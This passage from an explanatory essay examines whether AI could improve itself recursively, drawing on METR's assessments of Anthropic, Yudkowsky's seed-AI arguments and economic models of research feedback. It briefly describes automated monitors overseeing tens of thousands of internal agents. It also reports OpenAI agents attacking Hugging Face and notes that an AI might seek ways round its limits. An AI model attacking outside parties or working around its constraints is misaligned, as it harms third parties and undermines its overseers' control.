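METR then got access to much more of Anthropic's data and published two documents in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

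METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the pace of research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase.

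AI can account for most of the increase in pace without accounting for most of the progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused more than half of the rise, then without AI's extra help the pace would still be between 1 and 1.5. People and growing computing power would therefore be enough for at least half the present speed. On the highest estimate, a pace of 3, progress without the extra help would be between a third and two-thirds of its present speed.

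### Which epoch the figures suggest

| Measure | Result | Epoch it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of merged code | Over 80% | Beyond the fourth if lines of code count as improvements, otherwise the third |
| Anthropic's research work that Claude "leads" | 26% | Third |
| OpenAI agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person stepped in | Over half | Third |
| Speeding up a small training program | About 52 times, against 4 for a person | Beyond the fourth, on one narrow task |
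| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Third or fourth |

These measures give different results because they count different things. Suppose an engineer thinks of a better way to train a model and describes it to Claude in a paragraph, and Claude writes and tests 2,000 lines of code. Claude wrote all of the code and, on Epoch AI's scale, led the task, but the engineer had the idea. If Claude instead notices on its own that one number in the training program is wrong and corrects it, the change adds almost nothing to Claude's share of the code, but it is the kind of contribution that separates the fourth epoch from the third.

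In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in March that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, might not reflect how much of the real research AI was doing. One measure they proposed is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. That share would rise if a company replaced researchers with AI, but also if it just bought more chips.

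Anthropic's test of research judgement is the closest thing to a direct test of the fourth epoch. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed other Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

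The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so there was plenty of room to do better. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% both hold for the best model, it would beat researchers overall only if they chose badly in more than about 68% of cases, which seems unlikely for skilled staff. This fits Yudkowsky's fourth epoch, in which people and the AI make the same kind of contribution and people are still better at it. However, choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing what to research.

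The third epoch seems the best description of late 2026, judging by the companies' own accounts of who makes the larger choices. Anthropic writes that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals, and OpenAI writes that people set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. A company whose ideas nearly all come from people can still move much faster if AI carries out those ideas, a possibility that METR accused Anthropic of missing.

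### Working on a successor

Yudkowsky's epochs describe an AI that improves itself, but most of the work counted in these figures has other purposes. Anthropic's codebase includes the software that serves its customers, and the 800 fixes made that service more reliable without making Claude more intelligent. In Yudkowsky's terms, they did not increase Claude's self-encapsulation.

When AI works on AI, it is usually helping people build the next model. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 that OpenAI said had helped create itself. Staff used early versions to monitor and debug the model's training run, follow patterns in its training, and propose fixes. Staff also used early versions to improve the training and deployment of later ones, but the early versions didn't edit their own weights directly.

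The training program, not the model, becomes partly the AI's own work. The next model benefits from the change and can improve the program again, but it is a different network with no memory of writing the code, so it has to start by reading it. The reasons for earlier changes are available to it only if someone wrote them down.

Each round needs a new training run, which gives people more chances to intervene, since they decide when to start it and whether to release the result. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its controls, because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

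### Keeping people involved on purpose

In the 2002 paper, programmers do most of the early work because the AI is too weak to do it. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta want people to stay involved by choice. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that developers should aim for "co-improvement", in which people and AI do AI research together and each makes the other better at it.

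Weston and Foerster want developers to build benchmarks for research collaboration between people and AI, and to train models to do well on them. AI became much better at coding after developers deliberately trained it for coding, and Weston and Foerster think the same would happen with research collaboration. They want the benchmarks to cover the whole research process, from choosing a problem and designing experiments with people to working out together why something failed. They think that systems built to produce whole papers automatically speed up the output of papers without improving the research.

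Proponents of people and AI doing AI research together claim that this is both faster and safer than leaving the AI to improve itself. They argue that it is faster because AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself alone, and because people and AI are currently good at very different things. Past advances usually combined new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the AlexNet image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each took people a long time and many dead ends to find, so a good research partner should shorten the search. They argue that it is safer because people who take part at every step can see where the research is going and change its direction. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that takes no account of what people need.

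The argument that people and AI make faster progress together gets weaker as AI improves, because it depends on people supplying something AI can't. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Anthropic has already found that human review has become a bottleneck because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The safety argument requires people to follow what is happening, but it doesn't depend on speed. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. One automated monitor checks the agents' actions beforehand, and another reviews their records afterwards. The second flags about 100,000 records a week for more automated checking, and around 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. This is human oversight, but Weston and Foerster envision people being much more closely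 involved.

People who expect full automation doubt that human judgement will stay essential. Anthropic argues that ideas as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Choosing good research directions may then be another skill that AI lacks for a while and later acquires. Anthropic's evidence is the rise from 51% to 64% in its test of research judgement, and the 20% result is the best reason for caution. Anthropic also allows that more computing and data may never produce this kind of judgement, in which case progress would need a new idea.

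OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than the intern needs. The blogger thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts full automation less than a year away, and expects disaster if it happens that fast. OpenAI writes that its reasons for building automated research don't make rapid recursive self-improvement a goal worth pursuing, and that it doesn't yet know how to achieve such self-improvement safely.

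Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself, so either route may lead to much the same system. They differ from the companies mainly over what to measure along the way. They would judge an AI by how much better it and its human partners do research together, while Epoch AI's scale rates a system higher as people do less of the work.

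## The point at which self-improvement would sustain itself

At the top level of Epoch AI's scale, AI does all the research without people, but it could still stall if each improvement made the next one harder to find. A seed AI's improvements would have to keep making new ones possible after the programmers stopped helping, a condition Yudkowsky called open-ended self-improvement. In 2002 he compared it to a ladder and a chain of dominoes. He and several economists have since expressed the question of whether improvement would sustain itself in quantities that researchers can try to measure.

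### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky separates an improver from its content base, the stock of designs or knowledge it works on. In weak self-improvement, the content base grows but the improver stays roughly the same. His main example is human culture, in which knowledge has grown faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, while the human brain has barely changed. The evolution of our ancestors was also weak self-improvement. Intelligence and language opened up new possibilities and increased the selection for more of both, but natural selection itself did not improve.

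In strong self-improvement, changes to the thing being improved also make the improver better. A seed AI would be a strong self-improver because it would modify the same code it thinks with. Yudkowsky knew of no other process that worked this way.

Culture is a less clear example than he suggests. Writing, mathematics and computers have made people better at research, so the improver has changed even if human neurons haven't. Recent AI systems also fall between the two kinds. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the scaffold that made its changes, but the language model that supplied the ideas stayed the same.

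Yudkowsky concluded that the history of culture sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how fast a seed AI would grow. Culture has grown roughly exponentially, but it started with a powerful improver, while a seed AI would start with a weak one. The AI's growth could therefore be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

### From sparse to recursive improvement

The 2002 paper describes four epochs in an AI's ability to improve itself, separate from the epochs of understanding and of shared work.

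1. The AI applies a fixed set of routines until it has used up every opportunity they reveal, like an optimizing compiler.
2. The AI searches for improvements, and extra computing power sometimes finds more. But the cost rises exponentially, and only certain kinds of improvement are within reach. If each one takes ten times as much computing as the last, a million times as much computing finds only six more.
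3. The AI can see many possible improvements at any moment, though perhaps only minor ones, and usually has some left when the programmers next upgrade it. Only the programmers' upgrades let it see new kinds.
4. The AI's own changes sometimes make it smarter, more creative or better at understanding its design, which reveals improvements it could not see before.

The memory lookup routine from the earlier example belongs to the third epoch. The AI cut the lookup time from 80 to 60 milliseconds only after the programmers had enlarged its working memory. An AI in the fourth epoch might have found a way to enlarge its working memory itself.

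Even in the fourth epoch, the AI's changes only sometimes lead to new ones, so it still needs programmers to sustain its improvement. Yudkowsky left open-ended self-improvement off the list of epochs and discussed it separately.

### The ladder and the dominoes

In the ladder metaphor, each rung is a level of intelligence. From each rung, the AI can see a certain number of improvements, and the question is whether making all of them takes it to the next rung.

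Suppose an AI needs 10 points of improvement to reach the next level, but the improvements it can see are worth only 9. It stalls until its programmers supply the missing point. If the improvements it can see from the next level are worth 12, that one point of help leads to a gain of 13. Someone who saw only the long stall would have had no reason to expect this gain.

The domino metaphor concerns how many further improvements each improvement sets off. Yudkowsky thought people have good intuitions about the effect of a single change but are much worse at judging a chain, where the result depends on how the dominoes are placed relative to each other.

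He admitted that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located", or how fast progress would be after that point. As in his safety planning, he allowed that this point might come before general intelligence.

He was more confident that AI would not stay at the human level for long. It would stay there only if it ran out of ways to improve at exactly the level that people happen to occupy. Humans are the first species on our branch of the family tree clever enough to study the question, so there is little reason to think we are close to a natural limit.

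This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show that an AI could keep improving by itself. Self-improvement could stall at any level, leaving programmers to do the rest. Yudkowsky also had in mind an AI that people would design, whereas a language model that learns mostly from human writing might slow down near the human level, because that writing contains fewer examples of anything better.

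### Counting the dominoes

The 2002 paper gives no number for the domino effect. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses k, which in a nuclear reactor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, we can take k to be the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off.

Suppose the programmers make one improvement. It leads to k more, each of those leads to k more, and so on:

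total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying every term by k gives the same series without its first term, so total − k × total = 1. When k is less than 1, this means that

total = 1 / (1 − k)

| k | Total improvements from one by the programmers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit, until opportunities run out |

When k is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the total. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

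The formula also shows why an AI's share of the work is a poor guide to its independence. If k is 0.9 and the programmers make 50 improvements a year, the total is 500, of which the AI makes 450. In general, the AI's share equals k, so an AI could make 90% of all improvements and still depend completely on people, because every chain of improvements starts with one of theirs and eventually dies out. Claude's 80% share of Anthropic's merged code is an even worse guide, because it measures lines of code rather than improvements.

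In reality, k would vary. The easiest improvements tend to come first, which lowers k, while a change that makes the AI smarter can raise it. If k stayed at 1.1, one improvement would lead to about 117 in the fiftieth round alone. But no design has unlimited room for improvement, so k must eventually fall.

### Why k does not give the speed

In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Its neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, so every 10,000 neutrons produced 10,006 in the next generation. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

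The reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, as the fragments of split atoms decayed. Without these delayed neutrons, k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than they arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to AI. Some improvements, such as better software, could take effect almost at once, while others need new chip factories. An AI whose fast improvements alone gave a k well above 1 could improve very quickly. For today's systems, changes to a scaffold are fast and new training runs are slow. The total k could be above 1 while the k for scaffold changes alone was below 1, and the length of a training run would then limit the speed of improvement.

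He did not offer the pile as evidence about AI, and he noted that an AI, unlike uranium bricks, might look for ways round whatever was slowing it down. Fermi also knew enough about neutrons to calculate that the pile would reach k = 1, the point at which the chain reaction would sustain itself, between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody can calculate the equivalent point for an AI, because we don't know how hard it is to improve a mind.

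Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In the first, which he called an intelligence fizzle, returns on mental work are logarithmic. If an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself, it gains log₂(1,000), or 9.97 units. Adding those to the original 1,000 raises the gain only to 9.98, and further rounds barely change it.

In an intelligence combustion, k is slightly above 1, and AI would speed up growth gradually. He thought k was at roughly this level for the world economy, which had grown steadily for decades. In an intelligence explosion, k is well above 1 even for fast improvements. To support this case, he argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He thought this showed that better minds need not become exponentially harder to make, though he called the comparison greatly oversimplified.

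### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Counting improvements is awkward, because one might save 1% of a program's running time and another 90%. Economists instead ask how long software takes to double in efficiency, and whether the next doubling takes more or less time than the last.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple model to explain when self-improvement would sustain itself. In the model, AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. At first the computers can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. Later doublings need more papers, because researchers find the easiest ideas first, and the outcome depends on how many more.

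| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the second, each takes 25% less time, and if this continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before. Each doubling then takes the same time, because there are also twice as many AIs to write the papers.

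The general formula comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it as

rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

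If AI does the research on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to A, and we can replace L with A. Dividing by A then gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists often use the ratio r = λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times software doubles each time total research to date doubles.

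If λ is 1 and r is 1.25, β is 0.8. Each time software doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If r is instead 0.8, β is 1.25, and each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. The table assumes λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Change in the time each doubling takes | Days for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) |
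|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% shorter | 80 |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 174 |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 260 |
| 1 | No change | 300 |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 356 |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 738 |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 1,605 |

The chain of improvements ends when k is below 1, but when r is below 1, software in this model keeps improving, with each doubling taking longer than the last. An AI with an r of 0.8 could meet Yudkowsky's description of open-ended self-improvement, because its progress continues without programmers. It would not meet Cunningham and colleagues' stricter standard of self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to speed up with all outside inputs held fixed.

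### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all of its own research, so Eth and Davidson estimated r from human research. If the total research done in a field doubled while its software became four times as efficient, efficiency doubled twice, so r was 2.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
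| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

All but the last of these estimates come from Epoch AI. The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to current AI, and its 5th to 95th percentile range, 0.8 to 2.4, spans the threshold. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models. Eth and Davidson estimated r for algorithms in general by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science graduates, and they warn against relying on the result.

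These figures leave out some kinds of progress. Better scaffolds and better training multiply each other's effects, and new software can give an AI new abilities as well as making it cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might make the figures too low by up to another factor of two. Their best guess for r was therefore about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2, because their estimates credit research labour with all the progress, including any that came from more computers. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period they studied, so researchers could run more experiments every year and look for methods that only work on larger computers. With fixed hardware, AI researchers would have neither advantage.

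The lower range includes both a clear slowdown and a rapid acceleration. Eth and Davidson thought that acceleration was "at least decently likely" if people did not prevent it, but that nobody could be confident either way. A leading model can take months to train, which might delay acceleration, but better software could also shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency could cut each run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more capable model.

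Automation may have a large immediate effect on either side of the threshold. The computers that train a model can then run a very large number of copies of it, so the research workforce could grow suddenly. Eth and Davidson guess that this could cut the time for software to double from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year before progress slowed substantially. They think this might be about as fast as AI has recently improved from software, hardware and spending combined.

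A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates a probability of about 60% that a software-only acceleration would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten years' worth in that time. But the paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its authors put little faith in the specific numbers.

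### Whether today's loop is strong enough

An r above 1 matters fully only once AI does the research. At present people still do much of it, so better software adds less to the total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by breaking the feedback loop into three parts and multiplying them:

return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to software > 1

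Progress would speed up by itself if the product of three quantities were greater than 1. The first is the return to research, r. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

Cunningham and colleagues used a value of 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They estimated from data on how scores rise with computing power that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so tripling efficiency adds about 7.

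The second part is the hardest to measure, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual figure had been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The strength of the loop is therefore 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. At that strength, tripling the efficiency of software makes research about 1.9 times as productive, but the loop would sustain itself only if research became 3 times as productive.

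They conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration is happening now, but that the 9% appears to be rising and could cross the threshold in the near future. Progress can still be speeding up today, as METR found at Anthropic, because companies keep adding computers and staff.

The result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for leading models that range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If we again assume that research effort triples every year, the same formula gives the following results for these estimates.

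| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point | Strength of the loop at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

On the highest estimate, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. The estimates differ in scope, though, since the figure of 3 covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, while the figure of 10 covers every kind of software improvement. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

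The 9% is also weak evidence because it relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In a note (METR, 2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR called the whole calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration because they did not find the evidence for any particular obstacle overwhelming.

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which can happen when AI is good at improving only some parts of a system. Suppose building a model takes two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $50.5 million, and no further progress on it can bring the total below $50 million. AI research could speed up considerably while that step was getting cheaper and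 then slow down again.

A spurt could also be narrow. AI might become much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at work in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the skills that improve AI, so it could accelerate for some time without much effect elsewhere.

### Whether there is a sharp threshold

In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a process of improvement that feeds back into itself should either stall or grow explosively. Steady growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely. He did not consider the steady growth of human technology a guide, because the brains behind it had stayed roughly constant. His argument applies the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement to forecasting.

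Hanson replied that one can describe almost any new thing as either unprecedented or another example of something familiar. One kind of growth had led to another before, so he asked how closely an AI redesigning itself would resemble those cases. He also expected an AI's ability to depend more on accumulated content than on architecture. In 2013, Yudkowsky attributed roughly the combustion view to him, in which any one AI contributes only a small part of the world's progress, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this. That view still allows for great change, since Hanson had predicted in 1998 that the world economy might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.

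The formula for r supports Yudkowsky in the long run, because growth stays exponential only if r is exactly 1. But it also shows that an explosion and a fizzle can look similar for a long time. If r is 1.05 and λ is 1, the doubling time halves only after 21 doublings, or a two-million-fold improvement in software. In the table above, ten doublings take 260 days at an r of 1.05 and 356 days at 0.95. Someone watching over those months would have difficulty telling which was happening, and r would probably change before the difference became obvious.

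Christiano argued in 2022 that the returns on investing in AI would exceed 1 long before any rapid takeoff, so crossing that threshold would not be an important event. If he is right, the speed of a takeoff depends more on how much of the research AI does and how quickly each round of improvement follows the last. Soares replied that the discussion may have conflated several thresholds.

The numbers in this debate measure different things. For an AI company, the loop can include money. A better model brings in more revenue, which buys more computers to train a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could produce accelerating growth even if people still made all the improvements, with no help from AI. The 0.6 covers only AI's present help with software, not this extra investment. Eth and Davidson's r assumes that AI has completely replaced the researchers. Yudkowsky's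 2002 question is narrower still, since it concerns a single AI working on its own design, which none of these estimates measures.

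## Whether understanding code is the bottleneck

The estimates of r treat AI research as a single quantity, but researchers choose questions, write code, wait for experiments and decide what the results mean. Yudkowsky expected an AI that understood its own program to get better at the rest of this work too. His critics think something else would limit it, such as its knowledge, its surroundings, its general level of skill, a shortage of computing power or poor research judgement.

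### How much a faster part can speed up the whole

Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to parallel processors, holds for any process in which only some steps speed up. The steps that don't speed up limit the overall gain.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four of them spent coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks. Even if coding took no time, the other six weeks would remain, so the project would go at most 1.67 times as fast, however good the AI is at programming.

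| Coding's share of the work | Coding twice as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

The law assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way. When code takes little time to write, they may replace a week of discussion with twenty quick trials, and then the limit of 1.67 no longer applies. A critic therefore has to show both that the other work takes time and that better understanding of code can't shorten it.

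### Stored knowledge

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson replied in a post called "I Heart Cyc" that Lenat, Eurisko's creator, had learned a different lesson from the program. Lenat had decided that architecture, the general design of a mind, mattered less than people thought, and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. He therefore moved on to Cyc, whose staff wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to ask questions and read for itself. In 1993, Lenat and his colleague Guha called content "the bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI".

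If Lenat was right, an AI that redesigned itself would gain little, because the new design would know no more than the old one.

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind presented in 2017, counted against this view. It learned only by playing against itself, without human games or hand-written features, and passed the best human players after three days. DeepMind had also simplified the design by replacing the two neural networks of earlier versions with one. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that the developers had thrown away centuries of human knowledge about Go and the program had become stronger.

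Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that one more such tool was weak evidence about general intelligence. He argued that most software solves problems with complicated combinations of these tools, where the details matter more than the architecture. Yudkowsky had conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI.

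AlphaGo Zero needed knowledge, but it could make its own, because the rules of Go are exact and every game ends with a clear winner. An AI looking for better ways to train AIs has no such game, so it has to run experiments, which can be expensive.

Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. Hanson had expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's orderly database long before they could use ordinary human writing, and the opposite happened. Yudkowsky later wrote that systems start to generalize with less architectural complexity than he had expected. But these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is content. Neither point supports the claim that understanding code is the bottleneck. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, and language models became capable mostly through more data and computing power. Yudkowsky came to think that AI could reach interesting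 levels above the human one without recursive self-improvement.

### Ability that depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network programming library Keras, argued against the idea of a seed AI in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence belongs to a system of brain, body, environment and culture. A clever person who grows up alone in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", he wrote, and one born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few hard problems to practise on. In his view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the factory to produce more. He concluded that no single person or AI could design a better AI, because only a civilization can.

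In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with a rule for predicting coin flips, which comes from the mathematician Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

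(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67%. The rule starts with no information about the coin, but it soon predicts nearly as well as a forecaster who knew the coin's bias from the start. It fails on a sequence that alternates between heads and tails, where its estimate stays close to 50% while a person sees the pattern. The person's method is more general because it works on more of the patterns that the world contains. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns, but no AI will have to work in such a world.

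This answers the claim that general intelligence cannot exist, but Chollet's point about culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky replied that humans do far more than chimpanzees, so a better brain clearly matters a lot. He also thought that the limits of exceptional people are weak evidence about AI, because all human brains have nearly the same design. He cited Garry Kasparov's win in a chess game against thousands of people, who chose their moves together online, as evidence that large groups waste much of their thinking power.

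Chollet also wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers might make progress 50 times faster. He thought that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times faster would speed up progress by at most five times.

By Amdahl's law, faster thinking could speed up research 50-fold only if thinking now took up at least 98% of the time. That seems too high for a field in which researchers often wait for training runs. Yudkowsky's figure depends on his expectation that the researchers would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner. His disagreement with Chollet is therefore about how far thinking can replace computing. Both of his numbers are guesses, but economists have tried to measure this substitution.

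Chollet accepts that feedback can speed up problem-solving. In a clip from AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that people often get around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing. But he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, which would not slow down a single AI, but gave no argument for this in the reply. Chollet considers science the closest thing we can observe to a self-improving AI, so unless Yudkowsky's explanation is right, the progress of science suggests that such an AI might also improve only linearly.

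### The skill needed to begin

The AI researcher John Storrs Hall thought unlimited self-improvement was possible but would need a much more capable system than most people assumed. Hall (2007) began *Self-improving AI* by arguing that being able to build an equal doesn't imply being able to improve without limit. People may one day build a machine as intelligent as they are, and that machine could then build another like itself, but neither step would produce anything smarter.

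Hall first set out the evidence against unlimited improvement. Chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it. AI programs that learned, including AM and Eurisko, had always eventually stopped improving, and many researchers called the hope of doing better the "bootstrap fallacy". This was to be expected, because a program learns quickly only if it starts with strong assumptions about what there is to learn, and those assumptions limit what it can learn.

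He found the evidence on the other side more convincing. Each new structure that evolution builds gives it more possible structures to search through. AM stalled because its search space grew in this way, and evolution should have stalled at single-celled life for the same reason, but it did not. Science has no obvious limit either. A scientist can be stuck with the wrong assumptions for a lifetime, but other scientists start from different ones, and some of them make progress.

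Hall concluded that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before they could improve themselves without limit. He suggested that an AI with an IQ of 100 running at high speed might get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might take off.

Hall also wrongly predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, because programming was one of AI's weakest areas. Programming became one of AI's strongest skills while people were still choosing the research goals, so recent systems offer a fair test of Hall's main claim. They can program without matching research scientists in every other skill, and their programming has not been enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration.

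Running more agents doesn't by itself make up for the missing skill. Anthropic already runs tens of thousands at once, but many are copies of the same model and probably share its blind spots. Hall's community of scientists succeeds because its members have different blind spots.

Yudkowsky's proposal can answer Hall because programmers supply the skill the AI lacks until it no longer needs them. He later wrote that an AI well above von Neumann's level would clearly be able to take off, and that he was less sure the further below that level it was. An AI made of separate parts that it could test one at a time might take off with less intelligence than a person has. That describes the AI he had planned to build, but not a language model with opaque weights.

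### Waiting for experiments

An AI may write a change to a training program in a minute, but it usually needs a training run to find out whether the change helps. If these runs limit the pace of research, faster coding speeds it up little. Good researchers can save computing power by designing experiments well, choosing the most promising ones and testing ideas at small scale first. Sceptics reply that somebody eventually has to test those ideas at full scale.

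Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimizing company will use twice as much computing per researcher if σ is 1 and four times as much if σ is 2. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, so the ratio stays the same. Labour and computing are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

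The usual formula for research effort F is

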